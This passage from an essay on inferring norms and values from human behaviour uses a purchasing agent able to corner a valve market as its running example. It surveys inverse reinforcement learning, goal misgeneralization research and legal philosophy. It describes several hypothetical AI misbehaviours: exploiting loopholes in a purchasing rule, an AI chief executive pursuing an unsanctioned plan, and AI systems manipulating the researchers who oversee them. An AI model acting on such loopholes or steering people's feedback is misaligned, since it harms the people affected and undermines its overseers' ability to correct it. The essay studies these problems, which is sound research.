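Good predictions include people's mistakes. Prospect theory predicts well partly because it allows people to misjudge the importance of small probabilities. If the managers overpay for insurance against very unlikely shortages, a good model will predict that they'll overpay again. Whether the agent should overpay too depends on whether the managers were making a mistake or really care that much about shortages. In Manning and Horton's best mixture, about 11% of the agents were instructed to pick among the lower numbers at random. Including them improved the predictions, but no one would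 want such an agent to play for them.

Norms raise the same problem. Learning that managers tend to skip the three quotes on Friday afternoons would improve predictions of what they'll do, but it wouldn't give an agent that follows the norm a reason to skip them.

The predictions are hard to check where they matter most. These researchers could all test their predictions by putting people in the new situation and seeing what they did, but the company can't put an unaided manager in charge of 10,000 negotiations. And even if the company established that its senior buyer would corner the valve market, it would still have to decide whether to let the agent do it.

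## Why behaviour alone does not settle which norm produced it

Suppose the 40 restrained buyers have convinced the company that a norm held them back. The company still has to work out which norm it was. If no purchase in the records took as much as 5% of a market, at least three norms would explain them:

1. Stay under 5% of any market.
2. Never leave rivals without supply.
3. Avoid the regulator's notice.

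Suppose each of the 40 could either place an ordinary order or buy half the market, and buying half would have broken all three norms. Every record is then equally likely under each norm, so more records of the same kind don't change the odds between the norms, as with the thousand small purchases. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where several norms or values fit the same behaviour equally well.

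The three norms allow the agent to buy different amounts once it runs its 10,000 negotiations together. Suppose 10,000 sellers have ten valves each, and the regulator looks only at single orders of more than 1,000. The table shows the most the agent may buy under each norm.

| Norm | Rivals need 30,000 valves | Rivals need 98,000 valves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under 5% of any market | 4,999 | 4,999 |
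| Never leave rivals without supply | 70,000 | 2,000 |
| Avoid the regulator's notice | 100,000, ten at a time | 100,000, ten at a time |

The agent could obey all three norms to be safe and still buy the 400 valves the company needs. But many other norms also fit the records, such as "never run more than ten negotiations at once", and an agent that obeyed them all would again be the very cautious imitator.

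### Different rewards, same behaviour

The mathematical results are about rewards, but they apply to norms that a learner represents as rewards or penalties. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. The set is large and even includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy then earns the same amount. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it picks the right reward.

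Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, changes only the units. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. In effect, the manager gets a bonus for entering a situation and pays it back with interest on leaving. Over a whole course of action, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever she does. Her best plan is therefore the same too, even if the market starts to work differently, as long as γ doesn't change.

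Changing how the reward depends on an action's consequences is more dangerous. Suppose an ordinary order is worth 1.5 to a manager, and a bulk order causes a shortage one time in ten. For the agent, with its 10,000 negotiations, a bulk order always causes a shortage. Here are three possible rewards for a bulk order:

| Attitude to shortages | Reward if no shortage | Reward if shortage | Average for a manager | Average for the agent |
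|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes them | 2 | −8 | 1 | −8 |
| Doesn't care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes them | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

All three managers value a bulk order at 1 on average, so they all prefer the ordinary order, and no number of records would let us tell them apart. Even the noisily rational model gives them the same rate of mistakes. But an agent that learned the third reward would place the bulk order, because it now expects that order to be worth 10.

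Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If an action's consequences change, then for any average value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new conditions. This ambiguity doesn't matter while the world stays the same and the aim is only to act optimally in it. The problem is worse in situations that the managers could never reach, such as s*, because the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's prior, just as an imitator's actions do.

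The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after the action. A learner could instead require the reward to depend only on the situation and the action. In the example, it would then value a bulk order at 1 whether or not a shortage followed, which amounts to assuming that the managers don't care about shortages.

This assumption doesn't remove all the ambiguity either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count the unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 100 situations and three actions in each, there are 300 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 200 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) identifies these free numbers with a potential like Φ. But a reward that ignores the next situation can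 include only the average bonus for each action, calculated for the old market. In a new market that average is wrong, so potential shaping is no longer harmless.

Asking people to compare outcomes helps more than watching them act. If a manager says whether she prefers a bulk order with a shortage or one without, her answer immediately distinguishes the three rewards in the table. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough such comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, provided people's errors follow the noisily rational formula exactly.

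### Data from several environments

Observing people in different conditions also narrows the set of possible rewards. In a maze that Amin and Singh describe, someone always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the person passes through it when it's on the way. Moving the walls can settle the question. If the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, y must be rewarding, and the learner can estimate roughly how much.

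Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who could redesign the world at will would need few experiments to learn how much a person values each situation. The experimenter finds the best and worst situations by having the person choose between pairs. They then offer each remaining situation against a gamble between the two, and adjust the odds until they know its value to the person. One experiment can test many situations at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to recover a simulated agent's rewards was off by more than 5 for at least one square, when the largest reward was 10.

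Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in the effects of actions or in how heavily future rewards are discounted. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that data from several experts can sometimes train an optimal agent for a new environment even when the reward remains ambiguous.

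The company could test the three norms in the same way. A buyer who took 20% of a market during a glut, when rivals had plenty, would be strong evidence against the 5% limit. Buyers who held back in a country with no regulator would be evidence against the third norm. Looking for such cases is probably the best use a company could make of its records. They could rule out two of the three norms even if no one had ever faced s*, although a fourth norm that nobody thought of might still fit.

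These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their rewards into actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the learner doesn't know how much its experts discount the future. In a toy problem with two experts, whatever discount factors the learner assumed, some reward fitted the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalized badly to new tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats people's beliefs as unknown. For example, a manager might not try to corner the valve market because she thinks it would fail or because she thinks it would be wrong, and her behaviour would be the same in either case.

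### When the person may be irrational

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further and assume nothing about how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. The learner has to recover both p and R from the policy alone.

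Suppose the learner already knows what a manager would do in every possible situation. All of these explanations fit:

- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the worst action by her own lights. Her reward is −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- She is indifferent. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

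An AI that maximized the first reward would copy her. One that maximized the second would do anything except what she does, and one that maximized the third would have no basis for choosing an action.

The same trick works on sensible explanations. If a planner p with reward R fits her behaviour, so does a reversed planner with reward −R, because the noisily rational formula depends on β only through the product βQ, and changing the sign of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged. An AI that inferred −R instead of R would work against everything she cares about.

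Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the AI already knows what she would do in all of them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that, whatever the AI does, her behaviour can't rule out a reward under which the AI falls badly short. Its shortfall under that reward is at least half the largest that any policy could have under any reward.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as in Solomonoff induction:

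1. Any explanation produces the manager's policy when one runs its planner on its reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Each of the three silly explanations consists of that program plus a few lines of code. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation also has to say which of her actions are mistakes, and how large. That probably takes a lot of extra code.
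4. A sensible explanation and its reverse are about equally long, because "pick the best action" takes no more code than "pick the worst".

The third step is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include many details like this. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so a sensible explanation also contains information about whoever is judging. The other steps don't depend on the conjecture. Even if a sensible explanation turned out to be short, we still couldn't use simplicity to tell it from its reverse. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length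 doesn't solve the problem.

The learner therefore needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what another person wants and when that person is being foolish.

Another appendix gives an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with him, believe from his confidence that he has the winning pair, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. Knowing the steps of her reasoning might show which reward she has, if we could tell which steps were about the cards and which were about Bob. Watching her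 play other hands would help in practice, but only because we already make a lot of assumptions about people.

This result applies to learners that make no assumptions, but every real learner makes some. The noisily rational model with β above zero is itself a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-rational manager, and the 98.5% estimate for the norm against buying up markets depended on it. The assumption is modest and almost certainly true of purchasing managers. Assumptions about people who are mostly rational but make systematic mistakes are harder to justify.

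In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with the wrong model of a person, Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. After six days, a learner that assumes noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while a learner that allows for procrastination never assigns that a high probability. The essay also describes someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly, so good predictions are weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what somebody values.

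Watching someone for longer does not always reveal a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased person can behave exactly like an unbiased person in an environment where the rewards have a different scale. Telling them apart requires some intervention.

### A complete table of what someone would do

Christiano made a related argument in an essay on Arbital, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers it wide open.

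For the purchasing agent, the company could use this table to look up what its senior buyer would do with 10,000 negotiations. But the table would have many entries for s*. Perhaps she buys 400 valves if the chance comes up at nine in the morning, but the whole market if it comes up at six in the evening after an argument with a supplier. One of these is presumably a mistake, and the table doesn't mark which. Counting entries won't help, since people can make the same mistake most of the time.

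Good predictions include people's mistakes, so an AI with a perfectly accurate model of the buyer can only mimic her. To do better than her, it needs a model of her errors so that it can tell which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that it is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Standard machine learning can't supply the error model, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Asking what the brain is really optimizing might only yield the answer "reproductive success", which isn't what we want to know.

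Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for running a company. Cornering a market seems closer to running a company than to driving.

The table also lists what the buyer would say if someone showed her both entries and asked which was the mistake. Consulting those answers is reasonable, and close to asking for an approved plan, but they are behaviour too and may contain mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. The company would have to decide which of her answers to trust, and under what conditions. That decision is another normative assumption, though a more modest one than a complete theory of her errors.

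### Kripke's sceptic

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem a more general form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic asks how you know that "plus" has always meant addition to you. Perhaps it meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you had calculated before fits both rules. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about you settles which rule you were following. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein thought this, but the argument doesn't depend on whether he did.

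The same problem affects written rules, since their words have only a finite history of use. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies this to AI. Any rule has countless interpretations, and a capable machine may find one that is valid but that people wouldn't approve of. Suppose the company tells its agent to stay under 5% of any market. The agent could buy 4.9% every day for 20 days, or count every valve in the world as one market.

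One reply is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum if asked. For a machine, this amounts to Christiano's table, and it has the same weakness. People are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, so a disposition doesn't show which answer is correct. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which applies the argument to language models, adds that a training objective fixes the probability that a model will use a word for only a finite set of context types.

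Kripke's reply, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. You count as adding if your answers agree with other people's and they would correct you if you went wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* points out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is only compared with a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. On this view, the purchasing agent needs people who can correct it after deployment, preferably before it completes a purchase. That seems right where the community has a view, but there may be no settled norm about 10,000 simultaneous negotiations.

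David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that we should prefer interpretations that use the more natural ones. Addition is more natural than quaddition, so it is the better candidate for what you meant. For a machine, this means a prior that favours natural rules. Program length alone can't be the measure of naturalness, because Mindermann and Armstrong's silly explanations are also short. The prior has to favour the rules that people find natural. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* accepts that developers can build in a bias towards a particular correct rule, but objects that this doesn't give a model a general ability to follow rules.

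Machine learning needs something like the third reply, because every learner generalizes according to some bias. A language model has an advantage here because it was trained on a great deal of human writing, and would probably never use quus unless someone asked about it. But "never leave rivals without supply" and "avoid the regulator's notice" are both natural, so we can't use naturalness to choose between them.

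### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment showed that a network's biases can favour a rule its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent kept its abilities but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

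"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in training, just as the three purchasing norms fit the same records. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases counted. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training was consistent with either.

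The CoinRun failure was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got good results by varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level, after which the agent could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the new levels pursued the coin correctly without any information about rewards there. Researchers have since tried telling language models the reasons for a behaviour, including in an experiment on cheese preferences.

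Including a small share of training levels that distinguish two goals isn't always enough to teach an agent the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which two goals usually lead to the same behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, 1% was enough.

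To prevent goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the gap between its score and the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on exactly the levels where that goal differs from the intended one, so the training finds those levels and repeats them. They proved that an ideal version of this method can't produce goal misgeneralization. In practice, their best version worked even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it required the best possible score for each level. When no training level distinguished the goals, the method worked only if it could create such levels by editing others.

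The company could try this with a simulated valve market, where it would be easy to run 10,000 negotiations. But the method also needs a reliable reward in the informative cases. The maze designers could provide one because they knew they wanted the agent to reach the cheese. To score a simulated purchase of 70,000 valves, someone would have to know which of the three norms is the right one.

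## Extending a norm to a case its makers never met

Suppose the company learns that its buyers were following the norm "never leave rivals without supply". The purchasing agent has its 10,000 negotiations open in a market of 100,000 valves, and rivals need 30,000 of them. The agent proposes to buy all 100,000 and offer rivals the 30,000 they need at three times the price.

Whether that would leave them without supply is unclear, because they could have every valve they need if they paid. The buyers who followed the norm never had to decide whether this counts as cutting off supply, since none of them could have bought the whole market. So the company can know exactly which norm its buyers followed and still not know whether the agent's plan breaks it.

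### The labels a norm depends on

The gap is easy to see when a system's norms are written as formulas. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true now, next, or until something else happens. In its example, a robot looking after a sick person must give care from when the person consents until they withdraw consent, and then stop until they consent again.

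A formula can express this dependence on the person's last signal, but a standard inverse reinforcement learner can't. The reward it infers depends only on the current state, and in most states the person isn't signalling anything. In each of 500 simulated trials, the learner chose wrongly on 30% to 70% of the steps.

But the formula is built from basic statements such as "consent given", and a labelling function must list which of them are true in each state. The simulation supplied these labels. On a real ward, the robot would have to decide whether a nod, or a "yes" from someone half asleep, counts as consent. Kasenberg and colleagues admit that real robots may not have such labels, and suggest that a neural network might learn them from sensor data. That network would learn from familiar examples of consent, so it would have the same trouble with unfamiliar ones as a cloned policy.

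### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued over this step for decades, mostly using one imaginary rule. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) supposes that a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In Hart's view, a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

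Logic can't settle cases in the penumbra, because we can deduce what follows from a rule only after we have classified the thing in front of us. Somebody has to decide whether roller skates are vehicles and take responsibility for the answer. Hart thought a sensible decision would depend on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve. He also described a bad way to decide, which is uncomfortably close to how a classifier might do it. A judge notices that a typical vehicle runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats these features as the definition of a vehicle in every context, which would mean banning a child's electric car and admitting bicycles.

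Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that we rely on a rule's purpose even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck seems to be a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that we exclude a noisy car without thinking only because we would exclude it whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to keep walkers safe.

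Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger slept, but Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the other man and let the passenger go would have been unfaithful to the law.

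The noisy car also shows why purposes are hard to learn from easy cases. Both of Fuller's purposes exclude it, and they come apart only when something less ordinary turns up:

| In the park | Does the wording cover it? | If the purpose is quiet | If the purpose is safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy car | Yes | Keep out | Keep out |
| Silent electric car | Yes | Let in | Keep out |
| Army truck on a pedestal | Probably | Let in | Let in |
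| Buzzing delivery drone | Unclear | Keep out | Let in, if it flies high enough |

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's examples are better than his theory of language. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck as a memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. Nobody would have worried about the rule if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies. Schauer concludes that words carry meaning apart from the purpose of the rule they appear in, and that Fuller's example instead shows that clear words sometimes give a bad answer.

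A New York court faced this problem in Riggs v. Palmer, where a man killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The judges on both sides agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

Hart later accepted that a legal system could use a rule's purpose instead of its wording to define the rule's core, though he didn't think it had to. Schauer adds a reason to sometimes follow the wording even when the result is bad. Otherwise, judges, officials and police officers could rewrite a rule whenever they believed, perhaps mistakenly, that they knew better. A company should take this reasoning seriously before letting software make exceptions, because the software could make 10,000 of them in an afternoon.

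### What an AI would need to follow Hart or Fuller

An agent built on Hart's model has to recognize standard cases, notice when it has left them, and pass the rest to somebody with the authority to decide. Noticing is the hard part, because the valve agent might check its 10,000 purchases one by one, find each of them standard, and miss that together they are not.

An agent built on Fuller's model needs the norm's purpose for every decision, including the easy ones, but the records here fit two possible purposes. The buyers may have left some valves for their rivals so that the rivals would do the same for them in the next shortage. Reselling at triple the price would then defeat the purpose, because the rivals would remember it. Or the buyers may only have wanted to make sure that hospitals never ran out of valves. In that case reselling might be acceptable, since the hospitals could still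 buy the valves, though at a higher price.

Finding the purpose might not be enough either. Hart warned that a purposive decision isn't necessarily a good one. A judge in Nazi Germany who chose whatever sentence would best terrify the regime's critics was deciding intelligently to serve an aim. If the valve norm began as a way for established firms to protect each other from newcomers, an agent that followed the norm's purpose would be helping a cartel. Somebody has to make a value judgment about whether the purpose deserves to be served.

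Ordinary people seem to mix the two approaches. Psychologists test this with rules such as "no shoes in the house", which is meant to keep the floors clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, and someone with muddy bare feet does the reverse. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that people give priority to the wording but also consider the purpose. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a study in which participants compared pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, others the worse violation of a "no vehicles" sign, and others the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the sign influenced which violation people judged worse.

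Language models have picked up much of this. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), earlier studies found that models' judgements of rule violations correlated very highly with people's. Models also did about as well as people at telling an outright violation from the use of a loophole, and the valve plan could fairly be called a loophole. This is encouraging, but a case like the new shoes is not very novel. A model's answers also varied less than those of a comparable group of people. If half the trade would call the resale plan a violation and half wouldn't, a model that always gave the same verdict would hide the disagreement.

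### The exploding goldfinch and the teddy bears

The drafter of the park rule could have predicted an argument about roller skates, but some doubts are impossible to predict. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the fact that even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected happens. Schauer illustrates it with J. L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Competent speakers wouldn't know what to call it, whereas in Kripke's puzzle about addition everyone agrees that the answer is 125, and the sceptic asks what makes it the right answer.

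Stuart Armstrong gives a moral counterpart in *Beyond the human training distribution*. In his example, a company trains an AI chief executive to maximize its stock value, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI avoids the obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, but it switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting.

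The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such teddies, which brings them prestige. The teddies also turn out to be excellent listeners and very good at managing their owners' social media accounts, all as the AI had planned.

Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly good nor clearly terrible, and expects most readers to want more time and information. He distinguishes two ways in which familiar concepts stop applying as usual here, which he calls "model splintering". First, the AI benefits the shareholders while sending the share price to zero, although shareholders' interests and the share price normally go together. This is surprising, but people could assess it by estimating what the teddies are worth to their owners. Second, people have no similar method for deciding whether it is acceptable to make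 the teddies at all, and would have to compare the case with pets, servants or medical uses of human tissue.

He describes such a case as outside the *human training distribution*, meaning the real and imagined situations about which people already have firm or vague preferences. An imitation learner that met the teddies would be outside its training data, and the people who might otherwise correct it would be outside theirs, so there may be no existing human verdict for it to predict.

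People still reach a view in such cases. Armstrong accepts that it may depend on accidents, such as which analogy comes to mind first or how someone tells the story. But he thinks people usually extend their values in "non-stupid" ways. They rarely conclude, for instance, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. He wants AI systems to learn this skill because a very capable one will constantly encounter side effects that nobody has thought about. For example, it might hire someone who then spends their salary on making the teddies at home.

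Scientists also extend concepts to new conditions. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of mass, which physicists had to rethink when they learned that the world follows special relativity. But they could check the new concept by experiment, and scientists can drop a concept that stops being useful, as biologists dropped the "vital force". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) points out that we can't drop "suffering" from "avoid human suffering" when it becomes hard to apply. We have to redefine it, and no experiment will show whether we did so correctly.

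### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, published in January 2026, Carlsmith argues that this kind of extension is a large part of what philosophers do. They start with intuitions about familiar cases, propose a principle, and test it on unfamiliar ones. When the principle and an intuition conflict, they revise whichever seems weaker, hoping to reach judgements and principles that fit together. The familiar cases are rather like training data, though philosophers may also revise their judgements of these cases, as people do when they decide that eating meat was wrong all along.

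He gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, a question that may have no single correct answer. People may want an AI to settle it the way they would, even if they can't describe how they would do so. Teaching this to an AI may therefore be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it physics.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI needs to be able to extend concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and to be inclined to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability by default. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* similarly argues that AI can plausibly mimic whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. But a very capable AI could predict exactly what the senior buyer would conclude about the valves after a month of careful thought and still do something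 else, so Carlsmith considers disposition the main challenge.

Ethical dispositions may be harder to train than others. A forecaster eventually finds out whether a prediction came true, and a developer can use old forecasts to check a system's judgement. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on moral questions, such as how to treat pigs. Even if people come to agree on an answer, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

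He also thinks it is easy to exaggerate how much philosophy safety requires. An AI that follows instructions needn't have values that would stay good under unlimited optimization. Its concepts only have to hold up under the optimization it actually applies to them, and it applies less if it treats honesty, for example, as a limit on its behaviour rather than something to maximize. It doesn't take subtle reasoning to see that the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or copying itself out of its developer's control, are wrong. Borderline cases may matter less because they lack the features that made us care about clear ones. People also often get philosophical questions wrong and still get by, and an AI that is unsure can often ask.

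Most of this applies to the valves. Cornering the market would be expensive and unpleasant, but the company and its rivals would survive, and the agent could message the senior buyer before buying anything.

Carlsmith's main example of a case where asking may fail is manipulation. He thinks people would, on reflection, care very much whether AI systems were manipulating them, and that systematic manipulation by AI systems would be a catastrophe. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but people have no settled view about a lot of emotional rhetoric. Highly capable AI systems will be able to predict and steer people's reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can, so they will constantly face questions about influence that people never had to settle.

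Such a system might not have the ability or time to explain the situation to anyone. Even if it does, its choice of words could largely determine the answer. For example, the purchasing agent might predict that the senior buyer will say yes if it asks about "securing supply" and no if it asks about "cornering the market". Asking her which words to use wouldn't avoid the problem, because the agent would have to choose words for that question too. Armstrong's earlier post on the theory behind value generalisation describes the goal as "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human". He thinks the phrase is meaningful but that nobody can define it formally.

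Carlsmith suggests first building AI systems that don't go rogue and then using them to help with the subtler questions. But he worries that the question of manipulation can't be left until then, since a system capable enough to help with this research could probably manipulate the researchers.

### When people's own judgement fails

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, doubts that it is safe enough for an AI to extend norms as people would. He has argued for years that people have "human safety problems". Their judgement developed in a narrow range of conditions, and it may fail outside them just as a trained network's does. For example, a manager who has refused every bribe from valve suppliers for thirty years might still accept a far larger one. An AI that faithfully copied human judgement would then fail in the same way.

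In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai adds that relying on human evaluations doesn't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimizing against them. If developers train an AI on whichever arguments people rate highly, it may find arguments that exploit the raters' weaknesses. He also points out that people disagree so much about philosophy that much of it must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to either impose one tradition on everyone else or reproduce the whole range, including the mistakes, and he finds neither acceptable.

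Carlsmith's standard gives a partial answer. He asks what people would endorse *on reflection*, so an AI needn't copy the snap decision of a buyer who has just discovered that she can own the market. But people have so far reflected under ordinary conditions, with arguments from other people. Dai's worry still applies if an AI supplies the arguments, or if the question is stranger than any people have reflected on before. It is unclear how serious this is, because nobody has tested people's considered judgement under such conditions, and it is hard to imagine an ethical way to do so.

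### Copying how people reason

If copying actions gives no guidance in new situations, perhaps an AI could copy the way people think about new situations instead. Christiano proposed a way to do this under the name "learning the prior", and the AI researcher Beth Barnes later explained it as *imitative generalization*. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect cases where people know the right answer, and a separate set of new questions where they don't.
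2. Search for a set of written notes that would help a person answer the new questions. People judge how plausible the notes are, and how well somebody who believed them would predict the known answers.
3. Give the best notes to people and have them answer a random sample of the new questions.
4. Train a model to imitate those answers, and use it for the rest of the new questions.

The best notes z are the ones that maximize

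log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where xᵢ is a known case, yᵢ is its answer, and both probabilities are the judgements of people. Since there would be far too many notes and cases for anyone to score by hand, models learn to imitate these judgements as well.

An image classifier is supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but it learns to look for snow because the wolves in its training photos are standing in it. Armstrong's *Value generalisation 2* (2026) uses this as an example of a system that extends its categories blindly. Suppose there are 100 photos. A note that reads "wolves are the ones in the snow" gives each correct label a probability of 99%, and a note about the shape of the muzzle gives each one 95%. The snow note fits the photos better by about 4.1 nats. But if people find the muzzle note 1,000 times more plausible as an account of what a wolf is, that adds 6.9 nats to its score,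 making its total higher than the snow note's.

With 1,000 photos, the snow note's advantage grows to 41 nats, and it wins again. The search would then have to find a better note, such as "the wolves in these photos happen to be in the snow, but elsewhere go by the muzzle", which fits the photos just as well and which people would find believable. For the valves, the notes might explain why the buyers held back, and people would use their sense of what motivates a buyer to help choose among explanations that fit the records equally well. The method therefore takes its normative assumptions from people's judgement, so nobody has to write them down.

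In step 4 of imitative generalization, the model's questions come from the same set as the ones people answered, so it never has to generalize to a new kind of question. People do that themselves, with help from the notes.

Useful notes might run to millions of pages, and *amplification* is one way to handle that scale. It repeats Christiano's idea of imitating a person who has help from an AI. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. A new model learns to imitate the person and assistants together, copies of that model become the next assistants, and the process starts again. If the person and every assistant can each consult ten assistants, the fourth level has 10,000 of them, or one for every negotiation.

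The person at the top could ask who would go without valves, how the suppliers would feel about the sale afterwards, and whether people have faced anything similar. An assistant might mention merchants who bought up grain before a famine. This reasoning is a much more promising basis for a decision than a purchasing record, and none of the managers' actions would have suggested it.

Having many assistants doesn't guarantee a good answer, however. If three people each get a question wrong 1% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of one imitator are likely to make the same mistake. And if the person at the top asks each of 10,000 assistants whether a single purchase looks reasonable, all of them may correctly answer "yes", and she may approve the purchase of the entire market.

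### Does this escape the problem?

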